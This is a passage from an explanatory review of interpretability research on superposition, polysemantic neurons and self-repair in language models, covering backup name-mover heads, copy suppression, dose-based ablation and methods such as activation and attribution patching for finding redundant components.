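A hundred identical neurons that each supplied a hundredth of the signal would give the same result. We can tell the two cases apart by keeping a few neurons instead of removing a few. If the neurons are identical, we can read the feature from any one of them by multiplying its output by 100. But if the feature is spread out and other features use the same neurons, we can't tell from a single neuron which of them is on. In the next table, we assume that one other feature is also on and that its direction has random signs.

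| Neurons kept | Signal | Typical interference | Signal ÷ interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 |

If we read a feature from one neuron, the interference is as large as the signal, but with 25 neurons we can read it fairly well. This may be why a random fifth of a layer was nearly enough for some of the image-classification tasks in the previous section.

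Ablating one of the 100 neurons also shifts the readout of every other feature that uses it, by up to 0.01 for each feature that is on. If the ablation slightly changes how the model handles French, the neuron may contribute equally to hundreds of other things that nobody measured. So researchers can't conclude that a neuron has a copy because ablating it does no visible damage, or that a behaviour is the neuron's only function because ablating it damages that behaviour.

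Features can also be spread over neurons without any superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie along perpendicular diagonals in the space of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't overlap and don't outnumber the neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also reports polysemantic neurons in networks with fewer features than neurons. Neurons can become polysemantic by chance, too. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and others in which random starting weights happened to align several features with one neuron, and training reinforced the overlap. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence that a network has too few neurons for its features.

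### The trade-off between capacity and robustness

Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, so the five have a total capacity of 2, the number of dimensions. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so once it reaches that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

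Ten neurons that are exact copies always have the same activation, so they use only one of the ten dimensions available to them. The network could store other features in the remaining nine, but the neurons would then respond differently from one another and would no longer be copies. In a layer with a limited number of neurons and many useful features to learn, we should therefore expect features spread across neurons to be more common than exact duplicates.

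Noise pushes the other way. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network as a noisy channel and dropout as the noise. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry and D the dropout rate. After N layers with dropout, the amount that survives is roughly

- C(1 − D)^N if the code has no redundancy,
- C(1 − D) if the code has enough redundancy for each layer to correct the errors.

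With 10% dropout at each of 12 layers, a code without redundancy keeps 28% of the original capacity. A redundant code keeps 90%, because it gives up some capacity at the start but doesn't lose more at each layer. Marshall and Kirchner trained a deep network to preserve its input under dropout and found that the information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer.

### How noise changes superposition

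In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that dropout reduced superposition in small networks. They trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on a set of logical tasks and estimated how many features each one represented. As the dropout rate rose, the number of features fell steadily, by up to 50%, and most sharply in the narrow networks. They suggest that each feature takes up more neurons under dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. Marshall and Kirchner's work might lead us to expect the opposite result, because they expect moderate noise to spread each input over more neurons and to discourage neurons that stand for one thing.

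Dropout can favour spreading a feature over many neurons while penalising superposition, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one feature is on, with a value of 1, and dropout switches off half the neurons. Spreading the feature evenly over 100 neurons instead of one reduces the variance of its readout from 1 to 0.01, as it did for copied inputs in the previous section. But the same noise also adds a variance of 0.01 to the readout of every other feature spread over those neurons, so with F features the total is F/100. Spreading therefore reduces the total noise if there are fewer than 100 features and increases it if there are more. A ReLU with a negative bias can filter out some of this noise, so the real threshold may be higher.

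The blog post *superposition and dropout* also found that dropout generally reduced superposition in toy models, except when features differed in importance and sparsity was low. Marshall and Kirchner's prediction that dropout discourages single-feature neurons fits poorly with the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, in which dropout gave neurons more recognisable functions. Another post, *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output*, suggests a possible reason. The toy model's hidden numbers have no preferred axes, because rotating all the directions together doesn't change the output. Dropout acts on one neuron at a time, so it makes the neurons' own axes matter.

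The evidence conflicts more plainly for adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause the largest possible error. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue from toy models that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such attacks, and that adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced the reduction and traced it to dropped features. In one test, 30 features had large values and 70 had small ones, and the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70. This is not very surprising, because the attacks could change an input by more than four times the largest value any of the 70 could take.

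Bereska and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist attacks and found that the number of features rose by up to 100% with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. The two groups measured different things, since Elimadi could inspect the weights for known features while Bereska and colleagues had to estimate the number of features from activations. Still, the claim that robustness always reduces superposition looks wrong outside toy models.

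Developers now pretrain most large language models without dropout, as Liu and colleagues note. If dropout does limit superposition, newer models may have fewer redundant copies than GPT-2 but more features per neuron, and the result of ablating a single neuron would be no easier to interpret.

### Evidence from real networks

Elhage and colleagues could inspect the features in their toy model directly, but nobody can do that in a language model, so the evidence for superposition in real networks is indirect. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Gurnee and others looked for neurons that detect particular compound words in the Pythia language models. In early layers, single neurons responded to a compound but also to unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other combinations of the same tokens. This is what we would expect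 if the feature were spread over neurons that also serve other features, but Gurnee and others did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

Bereska and colleagues estimated that one early MLP layer in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model has about 20 features per neuron. The estimate depends on how well their method separates features, and they recommend using it more for comparisons than for absolute counts.

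Other networks show little superposition. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, and the models' performance collapsed once they had fewer dimensions than features. These tasks use the same features on almost every input, so the features lack the sparsity that makes overlap worthwhile. This supports the theory that superposition depends on sparsity.

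*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that activations can look sparse and interpretable even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. One explanation it explores is that text contains many sparse features, and that multiplying them by a random matrix preserves their superposition. A trained model may therefore contain overlapping features that come from its input and that it doesn't use.

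### Neurons that are interpretable alone

Some neurons seem to have a single meaning, which we would not expect if superposition were universal. Image classifiers contain neurons that detect curves, and the Pythia models have neurons that respond to French text.

The toy model predicts that important features can get their own dimensions while other features share dimensions. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives a reason why a feature's own dimension might coincide with a neuron. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes it convenient to store a feature in one neuron, much as it is convenient to store computer data in whole bytes. The residual stream has no such function, so its individual numbers have no special status.

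A neuron may also look simpler than it is, because researchers often label it by the inputs that activate it most. In the pentagon, neuron 1 responds three times as strongly to feature 1 as to features 2 and 5, so judging by its strongest inputs, it would seem to represent feature 1 alone. Yet removing it also reduces the readout of features 3 and 4 by about 65%. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and others, who found that the strongest inputs for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for real neurons.

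Even if a neuron detects French, other components may detect it too, so we need separate evidence to show that it is the only one. Ablating a French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but ablating one in a model with 6.9 billion raised it by only 0.2%. The larger model probably had other ways to recognise French, though the neuron may have mattered less to its predictions.

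### Superposition across layers

A feature can also appear in several layers. If layer 3 writes all of a feature to the residual stream, the feature stays there until another layer cancels it. A researcher who examines layers 3 to 12 separately may then find it ten times. All ten findings come from a single write, so ablating the component that wrote the feature in layer 3 also removes it from the later layers.

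If layers 3 to 12 each write 0.1 instead, the feature again appears in every layer, but ablating one layer's contribution leaves 0.9, provided the other layers don't change their output in response. Each layer might also spread its 0.1 evenly over 100 neurons. Ablating one neuron would then remove a thousandth of the feature, which is easy to mistake for no effect.

Shi and colleagues report that researchers who looked for features across several layers at once found many that were present in most layers and whose directions drifted gradually. We would expect this if several layers build a feature together, but an early layer could also create the feature and later layers amplify it. Shi and colleagues found no published limit on how many features a network can share across its layers, so we can't yet calculate how common such sharing should be.

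Overlap also makes it harder to trace a feature from one layer to the next. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies the strength of the connection between two features, calculated from the weights and the features' directions. If those directions overlap with those of other features, the calculated strength includes part of the other features' connections. For one feature in a small language model, the real connections and the interference were similar in size, so no threshold could separate them. A researcher who wants to show that a component is the only route to a behaviour therefore can't simply ignore all the weak connections around it.

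## Self-repair: why removing a component can change little

GPT-2 small can lose the three attention heads that contribute most to a simple language task and still do the task almost as well, because other heads change their output once the three are gone. The result isn't explained by a feature being spread thinly over many neurons, since each of the three heads makes a large contribution of its own. Researchers use the term self-repair when later components offset part of the effect of an ablation during the same forward pass (a single run from input to output), without retraining.

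### The indirect object task

In the best-studied example, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. The model assigns a higher logit to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56. Roughly, it finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

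Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that take part. Three of them, called name movers, carry out most of the last step. These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero). At the end of the sentence, they give more than half of their attention to "Mary" and add a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". Earlier heads detect that "John" is repeated and reduce the name movers' attention to it. The name movers also copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the five highest logits over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

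Removing these three heads reduced the margin by only 5%, though we would expect the model to fail without them. Other heads were now writing "Mary" into the residual stream. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest influence and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John". The backups are therefore degenerate components, not exact duplicates of the name movers.

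*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way of finding backups, reports the same effect on its own prompts. Ablating the three name movers changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from the single removals. Someone who removed only the name movers might conclude that they supply about a tenth of the margin.

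### Direct and total effects

To see that the name movers contribute more than this, we need to measure their contribution without removing them. The final residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all the components, so the logit of the right answer is also a sum, as long as we hold the model's final rescaling fixed. A component's direct effect is the part of the logit that comes straight from its output. Its total effect is the change in the logit when we ablate it and let every later component react.

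Suppose that component A has a direct effect of d, and that ablation reduces this to about zero. Let rᵢ be the amount by which the direct effect of later component i rises in response. Then

fall in the logit = d − Σrᵢ

and Σrᵢ is the self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then 0.3 has been repaired.

In a model larger than GPT-2, the sum was mostly positive. It would usually be negative if the total effect were at least as large as the direct effect, which we might expect because ablating a component also deprives later components of information.

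### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

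McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of response to ablation. When they ablated the attention heads of layer 18 on one prompt, the direct effect of the attention heads in layer 20 rose sharply, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In the intact model, some late MLP layers lowered the logit of the model's top answer, and after the ablation these layers lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call this behaviour erasure.

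In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The attention layers did more of the repair when an early layer was ablated, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 developed backups because of dropout during training. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. It may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

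### Partial and noisy repair

Removing all the attention heads in a layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads while models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families processed ordinary text. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every family.

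The repair was usually partial, and it varied a lot from one token to the next. Sometimes it was negligible, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Removing an important head will usually still cause visible damage, so removal is a fairly reliable way to find the heads that matter most. It is less reliable for heads of middling importance, or in an experiment on a narrow set of sentences where the repair happens to be complete.

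Some of the repair doesn't involve any component taking over. Before a transformer turns its final vector into logits, it divides the vector by a number proportional to its length, an operation called LayerNorm. If a head's output points in much the same direction as the rest of the vector, ablating the head makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

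new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit − d)

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so it has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat the figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. The figure also depends on measuring a single logit. If a competing answer in the example had a logit of 11 and the head didn't affect it, LayerNorm would raise it to 11.22. The margin between the two answers would then fall from 4 to 3.57, a drop of 0.43 compared with the expected 0.5. Studies that use the logit margin should therefore see less of this kind of repair.

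Rushing and Nanda also traced the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had found in MLP layers to individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer often made up for a tenth or more of one head's direct effect. But the neurons involved change with the text. For one head in a small Pythia model, no single neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

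With so much variation, and at least two mechanisms, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Copy suppression

Erasure is easier to understand in an attention head whose function is known. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which comes after two of the three name movers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", because words that have occurred once in a text often occur again. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which leaves more probability for "war".

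McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression, and found that it accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. They also checked the head's weights and found that, for 84.7% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" in response. The model still answers correctly because the suppression is weaker than the prediction. If we ablate the name movers, head 10.7 has much less to suppress, so the weaker suppression partly offsets the loss of the name movers' contribution to the logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10.

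Most of the remaining repair comes from backup heads, whose attention changes in the opposite direction from that of the suppression heads. Suppression heads attend more to a name when the name movers predict it, and less once the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

The suppression heads can also make up for each other. If head 10.7 is ablated, the predicted name keeps its high logit, and head 11.10 suppresses it more strongly than before. The effect of ablating 10.7 alone would therefore understate how much that head suppresses the prediction.

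### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation. They think later components respond to an earlier one in a fixed proportion all the time, and ablating the earlier one only reveals this. An ordinary ablation can't test the idea because it compares only two states. A later component would change between them whether it switched on when the earlier one disappeared or responded by degrees. So Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal in steps.

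They asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement that the model is reading, and a′ its activation on the partner statement. With m as the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a, a dose of λ means setting the neuron to

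m − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it takes its value for the partner statement. At λ = 0 it takes the midpoint of these two values, which carries no information about which statement the model is processing.

Any other ablation also corresponds to a dose. Setting the neuron to some value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The table below uses invented activations for two pairs of statements. In each pair, the model's input is the statement with the higher activation. The neuron's average activation over the whole dataset is 4.

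| Activations for the pair | Dose when set to 0 | Dose when set to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5.5 and 4.5 | −10 | −2 |

Setting a neuron to zero here pushes its signal past the opposite value instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with the average removes the signal for the first pair but overshoots for the second. In the actual experiments, some ablations that used the average had doses more than five times the normal signal. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore come from researchers unknowingly giving a different dose on every prompt.

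### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components respond to each dose. Before running any doses, they fixed a list of neurons and other directions whose weights raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". With the core held at dose λ, they replaced one later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose. The component's contribution, E(λ), is the resulting fall in the margin for the right verdict. It is positive if the component supports that verdict and negative if it opposes it.

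They propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information, and γ is a constant that measures how strongly the component responds to the core. If γ is negative, the component supports the verdict less as the core's signal gets stronger, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the component passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay.

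For example, one neuron's own contribution in the Mistral model is −0.39, and its γ is −0.40. The formula predicts a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model and almost zero at λ = −1. The measured values were about −0.76 and +0.04. An experiment that compared only these two states would show that the neuron stopped opposing the verdict when the core changed.

Of the 81 directions downstream of the core, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The test concerned only the slope, so a direction could be among the 68 even if a straight line fit it badly. Most of the lines fit well. With separate values of "own" for true and false statements, the line explained 82–91% of the variation for the median direction, depending on the model.

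Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sharp switch in most of these components. It doesn't show that the response is exactly linear, since the new doses lay between the old ones and a curve through the same three points predicted them considerably better. Beyond λ = −1 the response of most components flattens out, so the formula applies only between −1 and 1.

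The weights partly predict the strength of the response. A core neuron adds to the residual stream along a fixed direction, and each later component reads from the stream along its own directions. The more closely these directions align, the larger γ tends to be in magnitude, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But alignment doesn't predict the sign of γ. It also predicts the size of a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts γ, so we can't say it measures γ in particular.

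### The same test on the name movers

Since the true-or-false task was new, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect object task, where other researchers had already identified the components. They varied the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten later heads in the published circuit. Seven followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier work had labelled five of them as backups. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had a γ seven times as large as any other head's.

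Head 11.10 didn't fit the pattern, because its contribution fell and then rose. Its response became almost a straight line when Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that one suppression head affects the other.

LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three components that were checked, one in each of three models. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a neuron's activation with its opposite, unlike deleting it, may not shorten the final vector.

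These results don't show that self-repair has only one explanation. They come from a verdict at a single token and from ten heads in a small model. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays depends on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions, so we shouldn't expect it elsewhere. The compensation was also modest. In three of the four models, the components Ahmad and colleagues followed most closely restored 6–11% of the margin that the intervention had destroyed, far less than the near-complete repair of the name movers. They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is unaffected by the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

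### A backup that switches on, or a brake that is released

Self-repair may therefore happen because a dormant backup switches on or because a component that had been opposing the behaviour stops doing so. McGrath and colleagues had already shown with a toy model that either kind of response can hide the effect of an intervention.

The following table uses invented numbers. In both cases, component A has a direct effect of 3 on the logit margin. In the first case, B contributes nothing while A is present and 2 once A is removed, and the rest of the network contributes 1. In the second case, B contributes −2 while A is present and nothing once A is removed, and the rest of the network contributes 3.

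| Intervention | Margin if B is a dormant backup | Margin if B is a brake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate A | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate A, holding B at its original output | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 4 | 6 |
| Ablate A and B | 1 | 3 |

The first three rows are the same, so we can't tell which case we have by ablating A or by holding B fixed. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the heads they had identified as backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell sharply. This shows that the heads' response causes the repair, but the margin would fall in the same way if those heads were brakes.

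Joint damage that exceeds the sum of the damage from single removals doesn't distinguish a dormant backup from a brake either. If B is a dormant backup, ablating A lowers the margin by 1, ablating B has no effect, and ablating both lowers it by 3. If B is a brake, ablating A lowers the margin by 1, ablating B raises it by 2, and ablating both lowers it by 1. The joint damage exceeds the sum by 2 in both cases.

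Ablating B, both alone and after A, distinguishes a brake from a dormant backup. If B is a brake, removing it improves the intact network's performance and does no further harm once A is gone. If B is a dormant backup, removing it doesn't change the intact network's performance but does a lot of harm once A is gone.

If B is a dormant backup, A performs most of the function in the intact network and B can take over, so the uniqueness premise is false and the small effect of ablating A understates its role. If B is a brake, it can't perform A's function. The network was already cancelling 2 of the 3 points that A supplied, so A's net contribution was 1, and the direct effect may overstate its role. A could even be the only component of its kind, but the 3 points that remain after ablation must come from other components that already supported the right answer, because releasing a brake adds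 no support.

Ahmad and colleagues' formula partly answers the separate question of whether B responds suddenly or gradually. A component can contribute almost nothing in the intact network and still follow the formula. Another neuron in the Mistral model has an own contribution of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093, so the formula puts its contribution at 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 when the core carries no information, and 0.188 at λ = −1. By their definition it is a counterweight, but it looks more like a backup that takes over gradually, because it never noticeably opposed the verdict.

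A backup with a true threshold would behave differently. Suppose B's output is ReLU(1 − A) and A is normally 2. B's output is then 0, and it stays at 0 if we change A slightly. It rises only when A falls below 1. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact network, even if we know its activation, the effect of ablating it and how sensitive the network's output is to it. We could find the backup by lowering A in steps, as long as we went below the threshold.

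The evidence suggests that self-repair after the name movers are removed has two sources. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 act as brakes, opposing the right answer in the intact model. The backup heads take over some of the work by writing the right name once the name movers are gone, though most of those that Ahmad and colleagues tested seem to do so gradually. The name movers' function is therefore to copy the remaining name, as Wang and colleagues said, but other heads can do it too.

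### Why training might produce self-repair

Language models don't lose attention heads in normal use, so it is puzzling that training prepares them for that loss. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, and that networks able to cope with such damage would then do better during training, even without deliberate dropout. This conjecture still needs to be tested.

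Self-repair could also be a side effect of something useful. This is clearly true of the part due to LayerNorm, which developers include to normalise activations. It is probably true of copy suppression as well, since lowering the logit of "love" after "All's fair in love and" improves the model's predictions whether or not anyone ablates anything. McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative reasons why suppression heads form:

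- They may correct earlier heads that copy words too readily.
- They may stop the model from being overconfident. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 was enough to tip GPT-2 small from slight overconfidence to underconfidence, although this could be incidental.
- GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which pushes it to predict the current word again. Suppression heads may counteract this. But weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices, so this can't be the whole reason.

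None of these reasons explains the backup heads, which add support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the answer represented in the residual stream in a way that tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads might then be able to copy a name, but once the first had done so, the others would not have to. If the first were ablated, the error would remain and a later head would copy the name.

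Some evidence supports this. The backup heads also move names in ordinary text, so they aren't only backups. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, they began to copy the name. In GPT-2 medium, one head contributed less when its own output was added to its input, as if the task were already done. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but that parts with different overall roles could easily look redundant on one narrow task.

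Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in the base versions of their four models, before developers had trained them to follow instructions. Whatever causes it must already operate while the models are learning to predict text.

The iterative inference hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda's impression was that heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence are not repaired when ablated. Many later components depend on the output of these heads, so a replacement a few layers later might come too late. If that is right, the uniqueness premise should be safer for heads that perform early steps of a computation than for heads that write the final answer.

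## How to test whether a component has a duplicate

To find out whether one component could replace another, we have to change several components together or change one component in more than one way. The table shows how many times GPT-2 small must run on a single prompt for various experiments on its 144 attention heads, including the run of the intact network.

| Experiment | Runs |
|---|---|
| Estimate every head's effect from gradients | 3 |
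| Remove two suspected duplicates, separately and together | 4 |
| Remove every head in turn | 145 |
| Measure every other head's effect before and after removing three known heads | 284 |
| Remove every head and every pair of heads | 10,441 |
| Remove heads one after another in 1,000 random orders | about 144,000 |

In all of these tests, we have to choose what replaces a component's normal activation, and that choice can change the result.

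### What to put in the component's place

The simplest replacement for a component's activation is zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* considers the component's average activation slightly better, because zero is not a special value for the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that Chan and others object to both replacements because they can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. For example, if a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, its average might be 5, which later layers have never received.

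This kind of error can make a component look unique when it isn't. Suppose two heads are exact duplicates, but later layers work badly whenever either head outputs zero. Ablating either head then does damage, and we might conclude that nothing can replace it.

Copying the activation from another real prompt reduces this risk, but it only tests for what differs between the two prompts. If we copy activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", we can find components that carry the leader's identity. We won't find those that make the model answer with a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts.

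The choice of prompts determines which duplicates we can find. In the indirect object task, replacing all the names with new ones tests for components that carry the names. Changing only the repeated name, so that no name occurs twice, tests for components that depend on the repetition. Two heads might be interchangeable in one of these experiments but not in the other.

### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

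Noising corrupts part of a run on the original prompt (a clean run), while denoising restores part of a run on the altered prompt. With two inputs A and B, a simple formula connects the results. Let Δ(A) be the fall in the output when we corrupt A in a clean run, and Δ(AB) the fall when we corrupt both. If both are already corrupted, restoring A raises the output by Δ(AB) − Δ(B). The difference between the effect of restoring A and the effect of corrupting it is therefore

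I(A,B) = Δ(AB) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

This is the interaction between A and B. It is positive if corrupting both does more damage than the two separate corruptions combined.

| Arrangement | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(AB) | Effect of restoring A | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| AND gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Inputs that each add ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

A component that matters more when we restore it than when we corrupt it may have a duplicate. In a real network, the duplicate could be in anything else that differs between the clean and corrupted runs, and this comparison doesn't show where.

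Restoring activations can also make a component seem responsible for computation done by earlier components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives a made-up example in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to bring back "Prize", but that activation depends on the head having copied "Nobel". Restoring the head isn't enough, because the word "Peace" is still corrupted.

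The same guide suggests thinking of backup heads as inputs to an OR gate. This works for duplicates that are active in the clean run, but not for a backup that is completely inactive there. Copying its clean activation into a corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, because the backup outputs nothing in the clean run. Corrupting the backup in a clean run has no effect either, so patching in either direction can miss it.

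### What automated searches leave out

Most automated searches for circuits corrupt a clean run, so they tend to miss some or all of the inputs to an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* explains why the usual criteria for a good circuit don't correct this. Researchers want a circuit to be small and faithful, meaning that it reproduces the network's behaviour by itself. A circuit needs only one input to an OR gate to be faithful, so leaving out the other makes it smaller without making it less faithful.

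The resulting circuit is incomplete because the omitted input can keep the behaviour going when we remove the circuit from the network. A complete circuit needs every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate, since removing one input disables an AND gate.

The paper proposes searching for connections both by corrupting a clean run and by restoring a corrupted one. It classifies connections found only by corruption as inputs to AND gates, those found only by restoration as inputs to OR gates, and those found both ways as inputs whose effects add up. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing circuits found by the combined search did more damage than removing equally large circuits found by corruption alone. The combined search's results also varied less when it was repeated. With one method and circuits of 1,000 connections for the indirect object task, two circuits found by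 corruption alone differed by about 90 more connections, on average, than two found by the combined search.

In that task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role in the published circuit, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. This suggests that the classification detects real redundancy. However, the classification depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the search by corruption keeps many more than the search by restoration, some connections whose effects merely add up will look like inputs to AND gates. To limit such errors, the paper keeps the same number of connections in both searches.

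The share of OR gates also depends on the search method. One method found roughly equal numbers of all three kinds of connection, while another found far more additive ones. We therefore can't use these counts to estimate how common duplicates are, and we would need that estimate to interpret an ablation that does no damage.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Replacing every component in turn is impractical in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each of which would need its own run. Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all their effects from two forward runs and one backward run. The backward run calculates gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a small change in each activation. The estimate is then

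effect ≈ (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient

When both inputs to the OR gate C = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) equal 1, a small change to either input leaves C at 1, so both gradients are zero and attribution patching (AtP) misses both inputs. A search that removes components one after another would find one of them, but AtP calculates every gradient in the intact network.

A small AtP score isn't good evidence of a duplicate, though, because AtP can also give a small score to an important component that has no duplicate. Suppose an attention head's weight on a word is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the score s is 6, so the weight is 0.998. Replacing s with 0 lowers the weight by 0.498, but the curve is so flat at 6 that the gradient there gives an estimate of only 0.015. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest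 of the network.

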